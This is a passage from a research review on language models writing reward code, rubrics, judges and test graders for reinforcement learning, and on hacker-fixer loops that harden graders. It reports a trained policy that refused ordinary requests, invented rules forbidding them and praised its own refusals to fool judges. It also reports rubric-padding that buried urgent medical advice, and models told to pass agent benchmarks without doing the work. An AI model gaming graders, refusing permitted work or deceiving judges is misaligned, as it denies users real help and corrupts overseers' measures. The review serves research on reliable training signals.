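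Lacking a trustworthy measure of success is a bigger loss than the best results suggest. A designer can run an unreliable system ten times and keep the best outcome, but may not know which outcome is best without such a measure. Searching more widely can even make the result worse, because it gives the system more chances to find a policy that scores well on a mistaken measure.

The loss also depends on the task. Running forward has an obvious measure of success, and the humanoid did about as well when the model had to find that measure itself. Sportsmanship requires balancing several aims, and a person's comments made a large difference there. Skill at writing rewards for a given measure is therefore weak evidence of skill at defining success, especially when the request omits important requirements.

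Both experiments used older OpenAI models, so current models may lose less. Astra's results without a prescribed method suggest it can choose useful targets by itself, but Li, He and colleagues didn't compare those targets with a measure of success that people supplied.

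## Model-written reward code and rubrics for training language models

In some experiments, one language model writes the reward for training another, either as code or as a rubric. These experiments are closer to grader building than Eureka or the test-writing benchmarks are, partly because the model being trained can write things that mislead a judge.

### Reward code for language models

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied a search like Eureka's to GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model being trained was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each of five rounds, another language model, Kimi K2, wrote ten reward functions in Python. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the Llama model with each function, ranked the functions by the results on GSM8K's 1,319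 test questions, and showed Kimi K2 the ranking before the next round. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

Kimi K2 didn't have to write a reward for correct answers, because every training run also included three rewards that the researchers had written, two for formatting and one that compared the policy's answer with the correct one. With these three alone, the policy answered 43.8% of the test questions correctly. Adding the best of Kimi K2's functions raised this to 64.9%, and adding five, one from each round, raised it to 66.0%.

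The best function gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of the answer. The second-best gives points if the reasoning contains arithmetic. Both are forms of reward shaping, and a policy could exploit the first by padding its reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues found that the trained policy wrote about six lines on average and that its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones, so simple padding is unlikely.

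The researchers ranked the functions by F1, which combines precision and recall. By their definitions, it works out as

F1 = 2a / (1 + a),

where a is the share of questions the policy answers correctly, so ranking by F1 is the same as ranking by accuracy. The three fixed rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609. The average was 0.596 with a function from the first round and 0.632 with one from the last. A typical model-written function therefore made little difference, and most of the gain came from training on 50 of them and keeping the best.

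All 50 functions had passed an automatic check that they ran safely and returned a list of numbers, but some badly hurt accuracy, with one cutting it to about 3%. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to large penalties that outweighed the other rewards before the policy had found any good answers.

The experiment used the same test questions to choose the functions and to measure the gain, which makes the result look better than it is. The inflation is probably no more than a few points, since the 95% margin on each accuracy figure is about 2.5 points and the gain is 22 points. Retraining with two other random seeds gave similar results. But the experiment doesn't show that the chosen functions would help with other kinds of problem.

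The researchers also trained a policy on five functions drawn at random, and it answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the ranked feedback produced the gain. But the draw included the most harmful function, so the result mainly shows that one bad reward can ruin a combination. A fairer test of the feedback would compare these 50 functions with 50 that Kimi K2 wrote without seeing rankings.

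Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more freedom in *RLAR*, which trains policies on a mixture of maths, programming, translation and conversation. For each task, the agent, based on GPT-5, looks for a suitable reward in a library. If there isn't one, it can search Hugging Face for a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and turn it into a tool, or write its own checking program. For a maths problem, such a program might extract the final number and compare it with the reference answer. Because the agent can reuse each tool, RLAR needs about 80% fewer GPT-5 tokens than asking GPT-5 to score every attempt.

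The policies' average scores across all the benchmarks were:

| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Rewards chosen by the researchers | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 scores every attempt | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | about 47 |

RLAR ranks first for both policies, but the Llama results are weak evidence that the agent chose better rewards than the researchers did. For maths, the researchers' own reward was an exact match with the correct number, which is also how they measured success on GSM8K. Training with it raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 32.0% to 95.3% but lowered Llama's from 60.5% to 42.4%. A correct reward shouldn't lower the score by itself, so the other tasks in the mixture or the training settings probably interfered.

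RLAR also tests choosing graders more than writing them. Feng and colleagues attribute most of its success to picking the right tool for each task. The agent receives a reference answer, which GPT-5 wrote when the dataset lacked one. The K2 Team's agents, by contrast, had to create the task, find the answer and write the grader.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula for a rubric reward:

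r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where x is the request, y is the policy's answer, cₖ is one criterion, wₖ is its weight and s is the judge's score for that criterion. Many systems use only 0 or 1 for s and divide by the total weight, so that the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and a model writes a rubric with three criteria. Two answers might do as follows:

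| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 1 | Met | Met |
| Suggests ways to keep the baby comfortable | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Training would treat the two answers as equally good, although only A contains the advice that could save the baby's life. This is the fault of the rubric, not the judge, because the rubric gives comfort as much weight as urgent care and lets one make up for the other.

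A judge can also misapply a sound rubric. Developers often have one model write the criteria and another apply them. In *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to write mathematical proofs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored the proofs.

### Whether better rubrics train better policies

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both the rubrics and the policies trained on them. It starts from the premise that model-written rubrics tend to leave things out. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

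Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training begins:

1. A model writes a first rubric from the request alone.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
3. One model confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still there.

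The cycle repeats up to seven times, stopping early if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. On one set of requests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the repairs mostly sharpen existing criteria.

The researchers measured rubric quality on nine datasets of requests, with each request paired with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4.1-mini scored both answers using the rubric. The rubric got a point if the better answer scored higher and half a point for a tie, so random scoring would give 50%. RubricBench also evaluates rubric generators against human preferences (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*).

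Yang and colleagues then used five of the methods to write rubrics for 2,000 real user requests, and trained three small Qwen policies on each set. They evaluated every policy with five measures from three benchmarks, which gives 15 results per method. The last column below is the plain average of those 15 results:

| Method of writing the rubric | Preference accuracy (%) | Average result after training |
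|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policies) | – | 45.8 |
| Direct request to a model | 70.1 | 47.4 |
| TICK (checklist) | 71.0 | 46.6 |
| RocketEval (checklist) | 73.0 | 48.7 |
| ChasingTail (repeated refinement) | 74.0 | 49.6 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1 | 50.6 |

The rankings by preference accuracy and by training result almost match, with a rank correlation that averages 0.82 over 15 comparisons and ranges from 0.5 to 1. The exception is at the bottom, where simply asking for a rubric trained better policies than TICK in 9 of the 15 comparisons.

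This is some of the best evidence so far that a test that takes little compute can predict a grader's value in training, but it covers only five methods. The 15 results overlap heavily because they come from the same three policies. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rubrics for every method, so only the methods differ. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies, and a smaller model from the same family applied the rubrics in the accuracy test. If the two models favor similar responses, the rankings could agree more than they otherwise would.

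A separate test did compare models as rubric writers, although without training policies on the results. Preference accuracy for rubrics that each model wrote on direct request was, in per cent:

| Model | JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding) | Chat-Hard (difficult conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7 | 75.8 |
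| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 | 74.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4 | 72.6 |

The models differ by 24 points on JudgeBench but by only about 3 on Chat-Hard, where GLM-5.1 drops from first place to last. A likely reason for the wider gap on JudgeBench is that a model that can solve a maths problem can write the answer into a criterion, which even a weak judge can then apply. If so, the JudgeBench scores largely measure problem-solving, which is a different skill from writing rubrics for open-ended conversation.

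### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when a policy learns to make up for a missed essential with easy extras, as Answer B does. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a weighted sum of scores on automatically generated rubrics as the reward. They then scored its answers in two ways on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

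| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |

Training raised coverage by about 5 points, halved appropriateness, and made answers four times as long. The trained policy's reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

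The clinicians only wrote the criteria, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores. But two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In creative writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Adding the name of a specific item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording does. Someone writing a grader could run a test like this in an afternoon.

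Further experiments tested other explanations for the loss of appropriateness. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change appropriateness. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored it only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Changing how the scores were combined, without rewording the criteria, did help. When related criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, the policy recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

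The reason is in the marginal value of each criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, raising pᵢ always pays the criterion's share of the total weight, however easy it is. If criterion i belongs to a group that counts only as a whole, and the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, raising pᵢ pays

(weight of the group / total weight) × the product of the other pⱼ in the group.

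In the fever rubric, suppose the criteria on urgent care and on taking a temperature form a group with a weight of 3. The policy explains how to take a temperature in 90% of its answers but mentions urgent care in only 10%. Under the sum, meeting the urgent care criterion adds 2/5 = 0.4 to the score, and meeting the temperature criterion adds 1/5 = 0.2. With the group, urgent care adds 3/5 × 0.9 = 0.54 and temperature adds 3/5 × 0.1 = 0.06. Answer A still scores 0.6, while Answer B drops to 0.4.

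The researchers' full method, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric into two to five such groups and rewrite each group as a single description. It also adds a failure clause to each, such as not counting the group if the answer delays urgent care. A policy trained this way scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness. Both scores are higher than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed criteria. A hospital choosing between the two might still prefer the untrained model.

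The marking schemes in QED-Nano also do more than add up points. One gives 1, 4 and 2 points for three stages of a proof, lists claims that earn nothing, and limits the total to 5 out of 7 if the proof has a particular gap. Mathematicians have long marked olympiad proofs on a seven-point scale with rules like these. Qu and colleagues report that scores on two proof benchmarks rose along with the training reward, so model-written rubrics can work, at least where an established way of marking exists.

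### Policies that deceive the judge

Even a good rubric depends on a judge that can't be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human opinion as the source of correct scores. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used each small judge as the grader for training policies and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

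Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Before the policies began training, the judges looked similar. The table shows how closely each agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and what happened to gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies by the end of training:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
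|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with model-written rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, but the policies trained with it learned to hack it. Policies trained with the lowest-agreement judge received high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

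Those high scores also came from hacking. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade it and added text praising its own refusal. The reasoning judge had learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its standards, and the policy exploited them. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but this did not work.

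The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. The policy has 8 billion parameters and refused to write anything, yet it ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3.

This makes the RubricArmor results harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues also evaluated their policies on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so a high score doesn't prove that the answers were good. They adjusted for length and formatting, two common ways to impress a judge, and RubricArmor still came first. Nothing suggests that their policies learned to deceive. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, so a shorter run might have ended before the deception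 became common.

Preference accuracy and agreement are both measured on existing answers, so neither shows how well a grader scores the new kinds of answer that training produces. RubricArmor tries to address this by generating bad answers in advance, but it misses any kind that its attacker doesn't generate.

### How developers choose a judge

A training run can involve hundreds of thousands of attempts, so developers need a judge that is fast and cheap as well as accurate. Qu and colleagues compared candidate judges on two sets of proofs. The first had 438 solutions that people had marked. The second had small models' solutions to 60 problems from their own training set, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference.

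Their measure of error follows from how GRPO works. For each problem, they subtract the judge's average mark from each of its marks, do the same for the reference marks, and take the average absolute difference between the two sets. Suppose the reference marks for three proofs are 1, 4 and 7. A judge that gives 0, 3 and 6 has an error of 0, because uniform strictness makes no difference once GRPO subtracts the mean. A judge that gives 4 to all three has an error of 2 and would give the policy no training signal. However, the measure also counts differences in scale, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. A judge that gives 2, 4 and 6 has an error of 0.67, but its marks would produce the same advantages as the reference marks.

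The instructions to the judge mattered more than the size of the model. On the proofs that people had marked, GPT-OSS-20B's error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 marks on a seven-mark scale, depending on which of five prompts it received. The strictest prompt, which told the judge to reject any departure from the marking scheme, did best. On the training problems, GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 and GPT-OSS-120B had 1.16, so the researchers chose the smaller model for its speed. Showing the judge a reference proof made it slightly worse. The policy improved even though the judge's error was more than one mark.

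Judging becomes harder when the policy produces files instead of text. Dücker and colleagues at Handshake AI built BankerVerifierBench (BVB) to test judges on the work of junior investment bankers. An agent's output might be a spreadsheet and a slide presentation, and each task's rubric has about 100 criteria. Two bankers independently decided whether the output met each of 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

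About two thirds of the criteria were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding any unmet criteria. The researchers therefore use the F1 score for unmet criteria, which would be 0 for that judge and is high only if a judge finds most of the unmet criteria and raises few false alarms.

They compared their own judging program, Gandalf, with three others. Gandalf is an agent that opens the files, runs code and decides for itself what to inspect. Archipelago, the strongest alternative on BVB, extracts the contents of changed files as text and has a model grade each criterion separately. The cost is for grading all 24 tasks once:

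| Model | Gandalf: F1 | Gandalf: cost | Archipelago: F1 | Archipelago: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 | 0.742 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 | 0.765 | $144.64 |

As with SWT-Bench, the software around the model can matter more than the model. GPT-5.4-Mini in Gandalf beats the larger GPT-5.4 in Archipelago by a wide margin. Newer models aren't always better judges. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.849 in Gandalf, about the same as the much cheaper GPT-5.4-Nano.

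The remaining errors vary by type of criterion. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that ask whether a number matches its source, but on about 15% of those that require tracing a figure from one file to another and 16% of those about visual presentation. A rubric writer could therefore write more criteria of the first kind, for instance by stating the expected figure. Dücker and colleagues think such explicit criteria may be one reason why giving Gandalf extra guidance and data tools did not clearly improve its performance on BVB.

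The price differences add up in training. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf costs about $0.41 per attempt. The medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained for 300 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 prompts per step, or 153,600 attempts in all. Grading that many banking tasks would cost about $63,000 with Gemini 3 Flash and $317,000 with GPT-5.4, whose F1 is 0.028 higher. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate judge would train a better agent, so it isn't known whether the extra accuracy would be worth the money.

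## Whether models can make graders resist exploitation

Coverage and fail-to-pass rates measure how tests perform on existing programs, but a policy in training writes new programs and is rewarded for any that pass. The single test on "2024-02-29" ran every changed line of parse_date and still accepted a repair that gave February 29 days in every year. If a policy finds such a repair, average reward can rise while correctness falls, as Moya and colleagues showed.

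*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong repairs. OpenAI's audit of these tests had mainly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct fixes. For 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and it succeeded on 11 (22.4%). The newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

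These figures probably overstate the danger in training. Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the developers' fix on any input tried, but some of these patches may be valid alternatives. The attacker also saw part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training wouldn't see. When the fix was hidden and only differences on cases described in the issue were counted, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 10% of tasks.

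Wrong repairs do reach training data, though. Rajan examined 873 repairs from an open coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. Two models reviewed the repairs. Both marked 56 (6.4%) as wrong, and at least one marked 92 (10.5%) as wrong. No person checked these verdicts.

### An audit of 1,968 tasks

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, using 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works through the command line. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received each task's description and an instruction to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the grader's code. At least one of them succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

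A model judge classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with an exploit and found no errors. Many tasks had several weaknesses. One task requires a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents passed it in three unrelated ways without setting up a display.

The exact number of exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) lists 331, while a follow-up from October 2026 attributes the same 3,632 exploits to 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The two audits differ most on Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, where *Terminal Wrench* counts 13 exploitable tasks and the follow-up counts 47. According to Rajan, version 2.1 has since fixed problems in about 30% of the set.

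The audit measures what models can do when told to cheat, not how often they cheat on their own. A policy in training gets no such instruction, but the reward also pushes it toward cheating.

### Attack, repair and an honest attempt

Zhong and colleagues then used three models in a loop to repair graders, much as RubricArmor does for rubrics:

1. The hacker tries, up to three times, to pass without doing the task.
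2. The fixer reads a summary of the successful exploit and changes the grader or the software around it. It can't change the task description.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops early if the hacker fails three times in a row.

The hacker finds false acceptances before a policy can learn to exploit them, which shows the fixer where the grader is weak. Once the fixer closes a gap, the hacker has to look for a different one. The solver guards against false rejections by making an honest attempt at the task. Without that attempt, a grader that rejected everything would count as a complete success, because it would stop every exploit.

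An experiment on KernelBench showed how much the solver matters. In this benchmark, models write fast code for graphics processors, and the grader checks correctness and speed. To save compute, the researchers used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. The repairs blocked a standard way of submitting code, which the task's instructions recommended but the reference solution didn't use. The final grader stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution. The reward gap J was therefore 0, so a policy could not have learned anything from it.

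The researchers noticed the problem and showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed. The fixer then loosened two restrictions, after which over 90% of honest solutions passed and every attack still failed. The fixer had found and corrected one of these faults by itself in an earlier round, but repairs copied from other tasks overwrote the correction.

### Weaker models against stronger ones

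Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. The researchers tested its repairs against two stronger models, which couldn't see the grader. The KernelBench results include the loosened restrictions. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks: before | Attacks: after | Honest attempts: before | Honest attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
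| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 0 | 90 | 92 |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 | 17 | 76 | 65 |

The weaker model could read the grader's code when acting as hacker and reuse repairs from other tasks when acting as fixer. Without these two advantages, its repairs left Opus 4.7's success rate on KernelBench at 61%. All KernelBench tasks share one grader, which is why reuse works especially well there and why the researchers tested the final result on only one task.

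The 77 Terminal Bench tasks have much less in common, and the repairs also made the graders stricter with honest work. In one task, where an agent has to debug a statistical program, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This blocked an exploit but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

The difference between the honest and dishonest pass rates shows whether the trade was worthwhile. For attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised on its own, the difference grew from 37 to 49 percentage points. The researchers also gave Gemini descriptions of eight published exploits. Its success rate with these fell from 50% to 39%, but the honest pass rate fell by the same amount, so the difference stayed at about 26 points.

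Repairing the grader cannot fix some tasks. One requires the agent to overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but the grader cannot check this because it has no access to the storage.

### More rounds of repair

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger repair budget gives graders more protection. They first moved each grader into a separate container that receives only selected files from the agent. Then they ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each repair had to pass a review, and the repaired grader had to accept a set of known honest solutions and a new honest attempt.

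The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without seeing the grader | Attacks after reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| In a separate container | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
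| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Separation and the first five rounds of repairs stopped most attacks by a model that couldn't see the grader, and the last ten rounds added only one point. Protection against a model that could read the grader kept improving but remained poor. When Opus 5 could read the grader, 81.1% of its attacks on KernelBench still succeeded after all the repairs.

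A policy in training usually can't read its grader, but it makes many scored attempts and can learn which ones pass, whereas the test attackers had three separate attempts per task. The danger in training may therefore be somewhere between the last two columns.

The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repairing the grader once. With the same checks on honest work, 83.3% of attacks by a model that could read the grader still succeeded, compared with 63.1% for the full loop. Repeated attacks probably help because they expose faults in the repairs. But the full loop also spent about six times as much on model calls, which could explain part of the difference. It cost $1.45 per task, far less than the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for a new task.

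Removing all three checks on the repairs reduced successful attacks from 63.1% to 57.5%, but the pass rate for honest solutions fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Each check caught different mistakes. In an image-classification task, one repaired grader accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a new one because the grader no longer received a file it needed. The fixer restored the file and kept the new protection.

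### Confirming that a repair works

Rajan's experiments show why the system has to run each repair. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to block the wrong patches found in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the developers' fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. In a version without this check, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

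A later version of the system kept a test only if it passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the coding model's training data. SWT-Bench applies the same rule to the original bug instead of a wrong patch, and in both cases a test that meets the rule may still accept other wrong programs.

Graders can also remain exploitable after people repair them. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the resulting version, and Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them.

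### How much of the work the models do

Repairing graders tests a model's skill at validation, hardening, and diagnosis and repair. It is closer to grader building than SWT-Bench or TestGenEval because the model's work has to withstand an opponent. But each task already has a description, a grader, and usually a reference solution, so the models don't have to decide what counts as success. A repair can still change what counts as success by accident, as in the debugging task.

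Researchers also designed the procedure, which accounts for much of the protection. Luna made the repairs in every case, but when Zeng and colleagues stopped the hacker from reading the grader, the success rate of Opus 5's best-informed attacks rose from 63.1% to 91.2%. Without the separate container, it rose to 92.8%. A model asked only to "make this grader secure" would have to think of these measures itself.

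The studies also don't compare different models as fixers within the same loop, so they can't show which models are best at repair or whether models that write good tests also make good repairs.

### Repairing graders during training

Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this effect at Tencent in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already learned from 3,000 examples of exploits, and trained it on 256 programming tasks whose graders had eight types of deliberate weakness. When a check of the running code flagged a suspicious pass, the attempt kept its reward, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, tried to repair the grader for later attempts. A repair had to leave the task description unchanged, block the exploit and accept known good solutions.

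The last column shows how many new tasks each policy truly solved at least once in eight tries:

| Response to exploits | Training attempts that exploited the grader (%) | New tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| Repair before training, each task separately | 37.2 | 20.8 |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05 | 41.7 |
| No reward for flagged attempts | 0.14 | 38.3 |
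| Repair during training, each task separately | 0.30 | 44.2 |
| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06 | 46.7 |

This is direct evidence that model-made repairs can improve a policy. Repairing each grader separately before training fixed only 9 of the 256 graders and brought no gain. Copying repairs to similar tasks raised the number fixed to 192 and produced most of the improvement. Repairing during training, without copying, also produced most of the improvement. Doing both added only a few more points, which could be chance, since each set-up seems to have had only one training run. Copying was unusually easy here because each type of weakness appeared in 32 tasks.

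Another experiment used 32 tasks whose only weakness was too few tests. Isolating the grader repaired none of them. When the repair model instead added tests for unusual inputs during training, exploits fell from 22.3% to 2.1% of attempts. The reference solutions supplied the expected outputs, so the model didn't have to work them out.

Late repairs were much less effective. Lu and colleagues started repairing graders when a policy was already exploiting them in 88.3% of its training attempts. The exploitation rate in training fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps of training with repairs, the policy still exploited unrepaired graders in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks.

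## How well benchmark scores predict grader-building skill

The repair experiments didn't compare how well different models make repairs, so they can't show whether benchmark scores predict skill at repair. No published study appears to score the same models both on writing tests or rewards and on how well a policy learns from the graders they build. The evidence on whether benchmark scores predict grader-building skill is therefore indirect.

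### Which skills each benchmark tests

The closest benchmark to grader building dates from October 2026. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, give an agent a task and its environment, and the agent writes a program that should pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The table compares it with the three benchmarks from the background section:

| Skill | SWT-Bench | TestGenEval | Eureka | VerifierBench |
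|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Finding the right answer | Partly | No | No | Directly |
| Writing the check | Directly | Partly | Partly | Directly |
| Score design | No | No | Directly | No |
| Validation | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Hardening | No | No | No | Partly |
| Production at scale | No | No | No | No |
| Diagnosis and repair | No | No | Partly | No |

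Some of these ratings are debatable. SWT-Bench only partly tests validation because the model can run its tests on the faulty code but never on a correct program. TestGenEval only partly tests writing the check because it also rewards tests that merely record what the existing code does. VerifierBench includes a fixed set of attacks on the grader, whereas a policy in training keeps searching for new ones.

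None of the four tests production at scale, and only Eureka involves any diagnosis and repair. TAM-Eval and the attack-and-repair loops cover repair better.

### Scores for writing whole graders

VerifierBench has 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of them, the grader checks which functions an agent called and with what inputs. In 80, it checks the agent's interactions or their effect on a simulated system, such as whether a shop order now has the right address. The other 47 are software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent building the grader doesn't see a reference solution. The researchers then run the finished grader on hidden solutions, which include valid variants, ordinary mistakes and attacks. There are 4,993 of these solutions across all the tasks.

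The score is the percentage of valid solutions that the grader accepts, plus the percentage of invalid ones that it rejects, minus 100. Apart from its treatment of graders that crash, this is the reward gap J as a percentage. These are the scores of seven of the 19 models, all in the same harness, Pi:

| Model | All tasks | Function calls | State of a system | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 83.0 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
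| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 72.8 | 16.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 85.2 | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 71.0 | 0.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.2 | 57.5 | 30.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.7 | 64.6 | 27.6 | −8.8 |

A model that is good at writing one kind of grader isn't necessarily good at writing another. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rank correlation calculated from the results for all 19 models is 0.68 between function-call and code tasks, 0.36 between state and code tasks, and 0.15 between function-call and state tasks. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since each model wrote each grader once. But if model rankings differ this much between kinds of grader, a single test-writing score is unlikely to predict skill at all of them well.

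All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Astra's graders rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. In one banking task, Astra's grader rejected all nine valid solutions. Its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. Astra had tried the grader on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the lookup. The trial never produced a pass, because Astra had used up its 20 allowed runs.

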